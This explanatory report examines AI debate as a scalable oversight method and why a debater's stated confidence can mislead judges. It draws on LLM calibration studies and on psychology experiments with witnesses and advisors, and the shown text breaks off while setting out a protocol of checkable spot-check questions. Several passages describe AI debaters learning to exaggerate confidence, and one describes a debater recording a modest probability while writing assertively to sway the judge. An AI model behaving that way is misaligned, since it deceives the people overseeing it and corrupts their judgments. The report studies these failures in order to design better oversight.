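# Track records and spot-checks for judging how far to trust an AI debater's confidence

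## How AI debate works and why a debater's confidence is a problem

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who must check their work. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The judge does not need to know the answer beforehand, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But when the debaters make claims the judge cannot check, the judge may have little to go on except how sure each one sounds, and a debater that sounds certain can beat one that is honestly unsure. One possible remedy is a track record that pairs the debater's past statements of confidence with what turned out to be true.

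### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei originally proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. Two debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so raising one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. A model learns by playing against itself, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

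Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, rather than survey every possible destination.

AI debate depends on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the truthful debater wins more often, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question and ran only a small first test, on images of handwritten digits. A judge program given six random pixels identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the six pixels, the judge picked the honest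 one on 88.9% of images.

A debater's reward can depend on how strongly the judge favours its answer. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a scheme in which a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A earns A's debater a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model solve mathematics problems and another attack the solutions, and polled a weaker judge model eight times on each. If six of the eight votes went to one debater, it received a reward of 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25. Under both schemes, the reward depends on what the judge ends up believing, so whether a debater had good grounds for its confidence affects the reward only if the judge can tell.

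*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one model argue for one answer did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge verified the critic's claims instead of simply accepting them.

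### When the judge can check neither side

Verification is not always possible. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin that nobody ever reveals, where no debate about whether it landed heads can be useful. Milder cases occur in practice. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of human debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a physics question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, playing both sides, built a dishonest argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure. The honest side was "pretty sure" that the argument was wrong, because a different answer from its own would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but it could not point to the flaw.

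An honest debater in that position has a belief and a degree of confidence in it, but can't demonstrate that it is right. Suppose a target question, meaning one that the judge needs answered but can't check, has two possible answers, A and B. The honest debater argues for A and says it is 70% sure. Its opponent argues for B and says it is 99% sure, which implies a 1% chance of A. A judge who averaged the two would put the chance of A at 35.5% and award the debate to B. But if the honest debater's 70% is accurate, its answer is right seven times in ten on questions like this one. A judge who always sides with the more confident debater would then be wrong seven times in ten, which is worse than chance.

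Training makes this problem worse. If debaters tend to lose when they say 70% and win when they say 99%, a debater that learns from its wins and losses will drift toward 99% regardless of what it knows. Once both sides say 99% for everything, their stated confidence gives the judge no information.

Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this. They wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Both ideas need someone who can show the judge that a claim is overstated, and on a target question no one can. Irving and colleagues also observed that a win-or-lose payoff encourages gambling. A Go player who is behind starts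 a large fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of a win, and a bold lie may do the same for a losing debater.

The confidence heuristic is psychologists' name for the habit of taking a more confident speaker to be more accurate. Some AI judges clearly have a version of it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), rewording one candidate answer to sound more assertive moved the judges' verdicts toward it by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points under a baseline prompt, and by at most 2 points under the most resistant prompt tested. The nearest evidence on human judges of AI debates concerns rhetoric other than stated confidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories in which one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. Verdicts shifted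 8.6 points toward that side whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates that already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A debater is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. It is overconfident when it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. A debater can be calibrated without knowing the answers. If it says 50% on every two-way question and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a judge choose between the answers. A single answer can't show whether a debater is calibrated, since even a calibrated one is wrong on three in ten of its 70% claims.

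Forecasters measure this with scoring rules, which compare a stated probability with the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a speaker gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) builds on this definition. The Brier score, the best-known simple case, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. Lower is better. For a debater that is right 70% of the time, the score works out as follows.

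| Stated confidence | Cost when right (70% of cases) | Cost when wrong (30% of cases) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

In general, if *p* is the true rate of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the debater's uncertainty, and stating a different confidence can't reduce it. The second term comes from misstating that confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The gap between confidence and outcome has to be squared, because without squaring, our debater's average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only about 0.30 for saying 99%, which would reward exaggeration.

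On any single question, the exaggerator will probably get a smaller penalty than the honest debater, because the claim is true seven times in ten, and when it is, the penalty is almost zero for saying 99% and 0.09 for saying 70%. The exaggerator's higher average penalty shows up only over many questions. The 0.29 is the average penalty for a debater that knows as much as the honest one and merely overstates its confidence. The opponent in the example does worse. If A is right 70% of the time, B is right 30% of the time, so saying 99% for B brings an average penalty of about 0.69.

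### How overconfident debaters are

The most direct evidence on debaters' confidence in their own side comes from Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. They staged 60 debates on six policy motions among ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, the model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and wrote out its reasons, both hidden from its opponent.

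Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated bets should average 50 across the two sides. The opening bets, placed before either side had seen the other's case, averaged 72.9. The average rose as the sides saw each other's arguments, to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 at the close. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

To test whether each model simply thought itself the stronger debater, Prasad and Nguyen had models debate identical copies of themselves, with a prompt stating that the opponent was equally capable. Bets still started at 64.1 and climbed to 75.2. Telling the models that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the average opening bet to 50.0, but the average rose to 57.1 by the end. Showing the bets to both sides changed little (63.5 rising to 74.2). Instructing the models to think explicitly about how the opponent could win limited the climb most,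 to about 3 points, though from a start of 67. Human college debaters in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite put their chances at 65% on average, so the bias is not unique to machines, but the human estimates varied far more from one debater to the next.

The AI jury gave inconsistent verdicts, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, so nobody can tell which individual debaters were overconfident. The finding that confidence was above 50 overall doesn't depend on the verdicts and seems solid. A bigger limitation for this report is that the models bet on winning rather than on being right, and a debater may expect to win with an answer it has good reason to doubt.

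Evidence on whether confident models are right comes from a looser kind of "multi-agent debate", in which models swap answers and revise them. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that answers given at 90% to 100% confidence were correct only about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given at 60% to 70%. A model's second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with its first-round confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). The worst case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) is a Ministral model that averaged 98.1% confidence on a set of hard arithmetic problems and got 14.4% of them right. These models were not arguing for a judge's vote, and results vary a lot by model and task, but a judge who took such confidence levels at face value would be badly misled.

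### Two jobs for a track record

A track record could help in two ways, and it is worth keeping them apart because one can succeed where the other fails.

A track record could inform the judge. Suppose the opponent's past claims at 99% confidence were right only 60% of the time, while the honest debater's claims at 70% were right 70% of the time. The judge can then treat the opponent's 99% as 60%. The same crude averaging now gives A a 55% chance instead of 35.5%, and the honest debater wins. This can work even if the opponent doesn't change its behaviour, but the judge has to look at the record, understand it and act on it.

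Tying a debater's reward to a proper scoring rule could also give it a reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues did this for a model answering questions on its own. The model's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. They proved that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true chance that it is correct. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, a model rewarded only for correct answers was 63.0% accurate, with an average gap of 0.37 between confidence and accuracy, the same gap it would have if it always claimed certainty. Adding the Brier term cut the gap to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. On sets of questions outside the training material, the gap was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. This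 method works without a judge reading the debater's record, but someone has to know the right answers to calculate the reward.

Stating calibrated confidence and judging others' confidence well can reinforce each other, since a debater facing a judge who discounts exaggeration has something to gain from a good record even without a separate reward. This isn't guaranteed, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) treats the two as separate skills and trains models in both. Either way, a track record requires known outcomes, which the target questions don't provide because the judge cannot check their answers. Spot-checks provide those outcomes by mixing in questions whose answers the judge knows or will find out.

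## The view that people punish overconfidence once they see the outcome

Some psychologists think people use the confidence heuristic, following the more confident speaker, only until they learn how well that speaker's confidence matches the outcomes. After that, people go by the match. This is called the calibration hypothesis. If judges in AI debate behaved this way, overconfidence would be a much smaller problem. The evidence comes mostly from mock trials, where the effect is large.

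### The presumption of calibration

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, accept that people tend to believe confident speakers, but attribute this to a "presumption of calibration" rather than to gullibility. People who know nothing else about a speaker presume that the speaker is well calibrated. If that is true, the more confident of two speakers is also more likely to be right, so it makes sense to believe that one. Once people get evidence about how a speaker's confidence relates to accuracy, they drop the presumption and judge the speaker's credibility by that relation.

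Before the outcome is known, this account and the confidence heuristic both predict that the judge will side with the debater who says 99%. Their predictions differ after an error. A judge who uses confidence merely as a shortcut has no special reason to hold it against a speaker later, but one who assumed that speakers were calibrated should mark down a speaker who was certain and wrong much more than one who was unsure and wrong.

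People have a good statistical reason to treat confident errors differently from tentative ones. Suppose that "I'm certain" means 95% confidence and "I'm not sure" means 60%. A calibrated speaker gets one in twenty of the 95% claims wrong. An overconfident speaker who is right about only 60% of those claims gets eight in twenty wrong, which is eight times as many. One confident error is therefore decent evidence of overconfidence, while an error on a 60% claim is not, because a calibrated speaker gets four in ten of those wrong.

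### Two witnesses and one mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues ran the first experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness either said "I'm certain of it" or admitted not being certain. In half the versions, the witness also got a detail wrong, placing the thief's exit from the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim did.

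*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which 48 students read about a prosecution witness who was either confident or hesitant and who either made an error or didn't. They found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the hesitant one more credible when there was. A hesitant witness who made the error was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. Each of the four versions had only about a dozen readers, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

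The second experiment is closer to a debate. Its 103 participants read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses were sure about the accident and the weather, but only one was equally sure about what he had done earlier that day. Participants at first rated this more confident witness as more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about what they had done earlier.

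Accounts of the second result disagree. Jarrett reports that participants now found the hesitant witness more credible. Lebensfeld's master's thesis, *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated* (2022), which reviews these experiments in detail, reports that participants found the two similarly credible. In both accounts, the confident witness lost all of his initial advantage.

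The mistake was unrelated to the crash. Participants never learned which witness was right about the crash. They used one checkable detail to decide how far to trust each witness on a question they could not check. A debate judge who relies on spot-checks would have to make the same inference.

### Separating calibration from modesty and accuracy

The 2007 results may have a simpler explanation, which is that people prefer a modest speaker whenever something has gone wrong, whether or not the speaker doubted the right thing. To rule this out, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun added versions of the accident case in which the hesitant witness was wrong about a detail he had been sure of and right about the one he had doubted. He was still more modest than the other witness, but his doubts no longer matched his errors.

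The Brier score, where lower is better, shows the difference. The table gives the scores if both witnesses got the same detail right and the same detail wrong, with "sure" still counted as 95% and "unsure" as 60%.

| Detail that proved wrong | Confident witness | Hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|
| The one the hesitant witness had doubted | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| The one both witnesses had been sure of | 0.45 | 0.53 |

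Both witnesses are right half the time in each row, so accuracy alone can't explain a preference for either. Participants who simply preferred modesty would favour the hesitant witness in both rows, whereas participants who judged by calibration would favour him only in the first. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun concluded that good calibration explained whom participants found credible, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone did.

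In their other experiment, both witnesses identified the wrong man as a passenger in one of the cars, and the confident witness lost credibility as before. Participants then learned that the real passenger was probably the man's identical twin, and the confident witness's credibility returned to its original level. Participants had apparently been judging whether the witness had good reason to be sure, and had treated the error as a sign that he didn't.

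In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated the twin experiment online with 108 people and ran a reversed version with 109 others. Both witnesses in the reversed version identified the right passenger, but camera footage then showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 at three points and chose whose testimony to believe.

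| What participants had learned so far | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin experiment:* testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both named the wrong passenger | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Lucky-guess experiment:* testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both named the right passenger | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
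| Neither could see the passenger's face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Belief in the confident witness fell from 63% to 22% after he made one error about a passenger, even though the witnesses' main disagreement was over which car had caused the crash. With the excuse, belief in him ended a little below where it started, so the excuse worked slightly less well than it had in 2008.

These participants penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence. In the lucky-guess experiment, the hesitant witness turned out to be right about something he had doubted, and his rating hardly moved. This may be reasonable, since a single case of being unsure and right is weak evidence of anything. But if judges keep forgiving underconfidence over a long record, a debater can protect its reputation by claiming less confidence than it has, which a proper scoring rule would penalize. The confident witness's rating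 also fell more when he was wrong (1.71 points) than it rose when he was right (0.37 points).

### Why a confident error costs trust

Tenney and her collaborators treat the error as information about how well a speaker knows the limits of their own knowledge. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, give a more social explanation. Speakers can mislead, so listeners need a reason to believe them. Speaking confidently gives listeners a reason, because the speaker accepts a penalty if the message proves unreliable. On this account, a bad message should damage a speaker more if people believed them because they sounded confident than if people believed them for another reason.

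Four experiments tested this. In the first three, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident sender. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the unconfident sender more. The third and fourth experiments also let some participants choose between senders who differed in competence instead of confidence. People followed the competent sender, but when that advice failed, the competent sender lost less trust than the confident sender did. This difference is hard to explain if people only count errors, and it suggests that they hold speakers responsible for the confidence that persuaded them.

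If people believe confident speakers because those speakers risk a penalty for being wrong, then confidence deserves little belief where no penalty can follow, as on a target question. A spot-check can restore the penalty, provided that an error on it lowers the judge's trust in the same debater's other claims.

The lucky-guess experiment helps to show what speakers commit themselves to. Although the confident witness's claim was true, participants punished him because he had lacked the evidence to make it. Pozzi and Mazzarella suggest they did so because the same evidence could easily have led him to a false claim, and because one lucky hit gives no assurance about the next claim. They assigned people to the two experiments at random, so the final ratings can be compared directly. The confident witness who was wrong for a good reason had a final rating of 4.07, and the one who was right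 by luck had 3.43.

A record of only stated confidence and outcomes would rank those two witnesses in the opposite order. This matters less over many questions, because luck evens out and a debater that is often sure on weak evidence will often be wrong. Over one or two questions, a judge may learn more from the reasons behind an answer than from the outcome. But judges of AI debates would find those reasons harder to use. A camera can show whether a witness could see someone's face, but a judge who knows less than the debater may have only the debater's own account of why it was sure.

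### What short stories with clear outcomes leave open

The penalty also appears outside courtrooms. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had people choose a partner whose score on an emotion-recognition test would be averaged with their own, with a chance to win $50. In the written-statement condition, 222 participants read that one candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people on a practice round and that the other expected to have scored below average. At first, 68% chose the confident candidate. After learning that both had scored below average, 60% chose the cautious one. An AI debater that argues in text also states its confidence in words, so this is the relevant condition. Participants did not punish confidence conveyed by posture and tone of voice, much as Kennedy, Anderson and Moore had found in 2013.

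Even so, these experiments made the judge's task very easy. The statements were short, the speakers made one or two errors, and the researchers told the judge each outcome as a plain fact soon after the claim. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that evidence about calibration was readily available in the 2007 and 2008 studies. A judge of a long debate may have to remember how sure each side was about a dozen claims while following the argument.

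There is some evidence that this extra work matters. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), a later study from Tenney's group, some adults did a second task while they evaluated witnesses. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, each of two witnesses was right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Both then stated new facts with confidence. Adults without the second task believed the well-calibrated witness, while adults with it believed the one who was always confident, as five- and six-year-olds did. The distraction was artificial, and a judge who can reread a transcript has an easier job than someone doing two tasks at once. A written record of past confidence and outcomes might also leave the judge with less to remember. But the result suggests that people need spare attention to use calibration,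 and rely on confidence without it.

The witnesses were either certain or openly unsure, but real debaters will also differ by degrees. A judge may have to weigh 85% from a slightly overconfident debater against 75% from a calibrated one. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people make this kind of adjustment. Participants watched two fictional advisors through 120 trials with known outcomes, then chose between them whenever they disagreed. In one group, one advisor was overconfident and the other was calibrated, but both were equally accurate. Participants should have discounted the overconfident advisor's stated confidence by about 15 percentage points, but on average they discounted it by almost nothing. Individuals varied widely, and the whole experiment had only 60 people, so the finding needs replication. It suggests that someone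 can notice a glaring confident error and still fail to correct for steady, moderate exaggeration.

None of these experiments used AI judges. Some language models favour assertive wording, as people do, but that is no evidence that they will also penalise a debater whose assertive claims proved false.

An honest debater also needs its judge to believe it when it has a good record and says it is sure. Lebensfeld tested something close to this with 752 people, who read a woman's testimony about a purse theft. She was sure of the weather and the street corner but unsure of what she had done earlier in the evening. Participants then learned that she had been right about the first two and wrong about the third, so her confidence had matched her accuracy. Lebensfeld expected this to persuade them that her confidence in identifying the thief was also appropriate, a rating of 5 on a scale from 0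 (very underconfident) to 10 (very overconfident). But the average ratings barely changed after participants learned of her record. They went from 6.31 to 6.19 when she had seen the thief clearly and was highly confident, and from 5.54 to 5.57 when she had seen the thief poorly and was just as confident. Three minor details are a limited record, though, and participants may reasonably have thought that remembering the weather doesn't show that someone can recognize a face.

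## The view that confidence still pays after it is exposed

In the witness experiments, one exposed error could eliminate a confident speaker's advantage. In other experiments, involving financial advisors, work groups and markets for advice, the advantage survived even though people could see how well the speaker had done. An AI debater is in some ways more like an advisor competing for a customer than like a witness.

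### Two stock advisors with the same record

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) gives direct evidence for the confidence heuristic. In each of its three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The "moderate" advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the "extreme" one was overconfident. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release that preceded the paper, says there were 24 stocks. Both advisors called the same number of them correctly, yet two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

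The students also thought the extreme advisor knew more, and in the third experiment they tended to think this advisor had made more correct calls. Both beliefs were related to which advisor they preferred. The students could see the outcomes but still got the count wrong, which is a different failure from noticing overconfidence and forgiving it.

A made-up case suggests how that could happen. Suppose two advisors were right about the same 16 stocks and wrong about the same eight, but the moderate one always claimed 67% confidence and the extreme one 95%. The moderate advisor has the better Brier score, 0.22 against 0.30, but looks better only on the eight stocks both got wrong, while the extreme advisor looks better on the 16 both got right. A student with only a rough impression of who had looked better on each stock would favour the extreme advisor two to one.

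Hiring the extreme advisor was not necessarily a mistake, since a client who only needs to know whether a stock will go up or down gets equally good calls from either advisor. It may also make some sense to prefer bold forecasts, because an advisor who says 55% about everything gives a client little to act on. Sah and colleagues cite a similar argument from Keren and Teigen, who suggested that people prefer extreme confidence because it separates the options more sharply, especially on yes-or-no questions. Miscalibration becomes harmful when two advisors disagree and the client has to decide how far to trust each one's confidence, as a debate judge must.

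It isn't clear that more thoughtful judges would do better. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, leaned more toward the extreme advisor. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people high in a related trait, reflective thinking, rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. That would suit an honest debater, who should be sure of some claims and unsure of others.

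People have a decent reason to trust confidence in much of ordinary life. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, paid pairs of people to confer and identify a target that only one of them had strong information about. Their first experiment, on recognising faces, supported the idea that knowledge makes people confident and that their confidence persuades others. But the partners shared an interest in getting the answer right, whereas in AI debate at least one side is rewarded for making the judge believe something false.

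### Status that outlasts the error

Anderson, Brion and colleagues, in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), asked why so many people believe they are better than others when they are so often wrong. Earlier explanations appealed to self-esteem. They proposed that overconfidence also earns people respect and influence in a group. In three of their six studies, overconfident people gained higher status, whether the group met briefly or lasted longer. A fourth study examined how overconfident people behave. They tend to speak first, talk with authority and defer little to others, and the people around them take this for competence.

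None of that contradicts the calibration hypothesis, which predicts that people will trust confidence when they haven't seen the outcomes. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested what happens once people have seen them, in three studies published in 2013. In some of this work they measured overconfidence that arose naturally in groups, and in some they created it through tone of voice and posture. Confident people started with higher status. Tenney and colleagues recount that participants then received clear, objective information about how well each person had performed, but still did not give the overconfident people lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

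If judges treated debaters this way, a debater that exaggerated its confidence would gain influence whenever nobody checked its claims and would end up no worse off than an honest rival when somebody did. Even a complete track record could not deter exaggeration.

### Why a confident manner is hard to punish

In 2019 Tenney and colleagues, including Anderson and Moore, tried to reconcile these results with the witness experiments. Their explanation is plausible deniability. A test score can disprove someone's claim to have done better than most people, but not the confidence they express by speaking loudly, because nobody can say whether they meant they were 60%, 70% or 95% sure.

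In the first half of the partner-choice experiment described earlier, people turned against a candidate who had boasted in writing. In the second half, participants watched 30-second videos in which neither candidate mentioned the test. The confident candidate spread his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. The researchers repeated the comparison with female candidates, with a harder task, and with live meetings instead of videos. The table shows the share of participants who chose the confident candidate before and after learning that both candidates had scored the same, and no better than average.

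| Version | Confidence stated in writing | Confidence shown by manner |
|---|---|---|
| Male candidates, online (444 people) | 68% → 40% | 69% → 67% |
| Harder task, online (201 people) | 59% → 36% | 69% → 66% |
| Female candidates, online (311 people) | 69% → 38% | 71% → 66% |
| Live meetings (256 people) | 60% → 37% | 66% → 65% |

The pattern is very consistent, but a confident manner still had a downside once it was exposed. Participants also rated each candidate's appeal as a partner from 1 to 6. In the first version, the confident man's rating fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on video, only slightly less than his fall from 4.39 to 2.80 in writing. The format mattered more for the cautious man, whose rating dropped from 3.07 to 2.45 on video but stayed at 3.19 in writing, where he had predicted his own poor score. The ratings of the female candidates moved in much the same way. In those two versions,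 putting confidence into words mainly helped the person who had admitted doubt. In the live version, it also hurt the boaster considerably more. An honest debater therefore itself stands to benefit from explicit statements of confidence.

Two further experiments tested the explanation directly. In one, both candidates claimed after scoring poorly that they had never been confident. Participants rated the believability of this denial and the candidate's trustworthiness together on a six-point scale, giving 3.63 to the man who had only acted confident and 2.33 to the man who had said he was confident.

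In the other study, 536 people watched videos of two men tapping answers into a tablet, one nodding briskly and the other hesitating. Some participants believed the men were taking the test, and others believed they were rating products online. After the poor scores came out, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% among people who thought he had been taking the test, but only from 77% to 63% among the rest. Both groups saw the same videos, so the difference came from whether participants could connect his confidence to his poor score.

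Wording also affects how easily a forecaster can deny having been wrong. In Medical Xpress (2018), Meikle, one of the researchers, discusses Adelman's prediction that a war would be a "cakewalk". Confident forecasts usually leave some room for denial, but "cakewalk" leaves almost none because a single death is enough to dispute it.

AI debaters that argue in text have no posture, but they can still sound confident. "The evidence clearly favours A" sounds certain but commits the debater to very little. If A turns out to be wrong, the debater can say it only meant that A was the likelier answer, and nobody scoring its track record can tell whether "clearly" meant 75% or 99%. The rewording test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* showed that assertive wording influences some AI judges. For a track record to be useful, each debater therefore has to attach a probability to a specific claim before the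 outcome is revealed.

A debater could still enter 70% for the record and then write as if there were no doubt at all. They would look honest on the record while persuading the judge through their prose. In the 2019 experiments that combined written statements with a visible manner, the two always agreed, so we can't tell from them which one a judge would hold against the speaker.

Tenney and colleagues mention that people whose overconfidence is exposed can also attack whoever reports the error, for instance by calling the test inaccurate. A debater could likewise dispute the answer to a spot-check, so the judge needs a reason to trust that answer which doesn't depend on either debater.

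### Advisors who compete for customers

In the studies described so far, experimenters fixed the speakers' confidence, but real advisors can adjust theirs to suit the audience. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisors may knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect it to help them or expect admitting uncertainty to hurt them, and that published research gives this expectation some support.

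For *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Radzevick and Moore ran one experiment in which advisors competed to sell their advice and another in which each advisor had a single customer. Advisors were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. In a third experiment, competition drove overconfidence even when some advisors were better than others.

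Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* quotes a New Scientist article by Peter Aldhous that describes one of Moore's markets in more detail. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when a buyer could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this tendency.

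This is probably the most worrying result for track records. The buyers had money at stake and reacted to past errors in the right direction, but they still favored confident advisors. The setup also resembles debate, where two debaters compete for one judge. Competition makes it riskier for an advisor to admit doubt, because the customer may go to a rival who sounds surer. The same pressure would push a debater in training from stating 70% confidence toward stating 99%.

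The comparison has limits. Buyers chose before seeing the advice, so they had little to go on except stated confidence and their memory of at most seven earlier rounds. A debate judge reads both sides' arguments and could have a much longer written record.

A longer record may not be enough, though. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published an account of an experiment in which participants predicted a fictitious stock's price with help from advisors who performed above, at or below chance. Participants met each advisor many times and still followed the advice more than the results justified. Computer models of their beliefs suggested that they started with optimistic expectations and then showed confirmation bias, reading new evidence as support for what they already thought. The experiment concerned accuracy rather than stated confidence, but a debater that makes a strong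 first impression could benefit from the same bias.

### Where the two views really disagree

Plausible deniability explains the group studies fairly well, but it doesn't so easily explain why most students preferred the overconfident stock advisor. The advisors gave likelihoods for particular stocks, so their confidence was explicit and tied to outcomes.

This is probably because one mistake is enough to embarrass a witness who said "I'm certain", while an advisor who said 95% and was wrong can fairly reply that one such call in twenty should fail. The advisor's overconfidence shows only across many calls, and the students would have had to tally those themselves. Sah and colleagues likewise suspected that participants found calibration harder to judge in the stock experiments than in the witness ones. In AI debate, judges therefore need to ask for numbers, but someone also has to tally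 the results and show the judge how often the debater's 95% claims came true.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore measured status, while the witness experiments measured whether people believed what someone said. In their final experiment, Tenney and colleagues measured both perceived competence and belief. They had 302 students play managers judging two advisors, each of whom had been right about one business decision and wrong about another. One advisor had been confident about both decisions, and the other, more cautious advisor about only one. When the advisors had also put their confidence in writing, 58% of the students picked the cautious advisor as better at the job, a margin that could be due to chance, but 68% believed the cautious advisor about a further decision. When the advisors conveyed their confidence only through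 voice and body language, the figures were 55% and 62%.

So people may keep respecting an overconfident speaker somewhat more than they keep believing what the speaker says. The findings on status are therefore less alarming for AI debate than they first look, because a judge has to decide what to believe. But a judge's low opinion of a debater is reassuring only if it changes the verdict, and it may not. Sah and colleagues point out that someone might say they dislike an overconfident advisor and still shift their own estimate toward that advisor's answer.

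How much confidence helps also depends on the kind of decision. Price and Stone's students chose whom to hire, and the buyers in Moore's market chose one seller out of four. In an all-or-nothing choice, a slight preference for the more confident seller gives that seller the whole sale, whereas a person weighing advice can move part of the way toward each advisor. If a debate judge simply names a winner, a slight lean toward the more confident side decides every close case. If the reward instead follows the judge's degree of belief, as in the schemes described earlier, a judge who leans 55% toward the exaggerator gives it 0.55 and the honest debater 0.45. Exaggeration still increases a debater's reward under that rule, but by much less, so a modest penalty from a track record is more likely to outweigh the gain.

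## The proposal to mix checkable questions into debates

A track record can outweigh the gain from exaggeration only after someone has compiled it. The proposal is to mix spot-checks among the target questions, score each debater's stated confidence on the spot-checks, and use those scores when the debaters argue about the target questions.

### How the protocol would work

Suppose a research funder has a list of 1,000 published laboratory findings and wants to know which would hold up if someone repeated the experiments, but it can afford to repeat only 100. Two AI debaters argue about each finding before a judge who is not an expert in the field.

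1. Before arguing, each debater gives its answer and the probability that this answer is correct (not that it will win the debate), such as "this finding will hold up, 70%". A program stores both, so the debater can't revise them later.
2. The debaters argue about all 1,000 findings.
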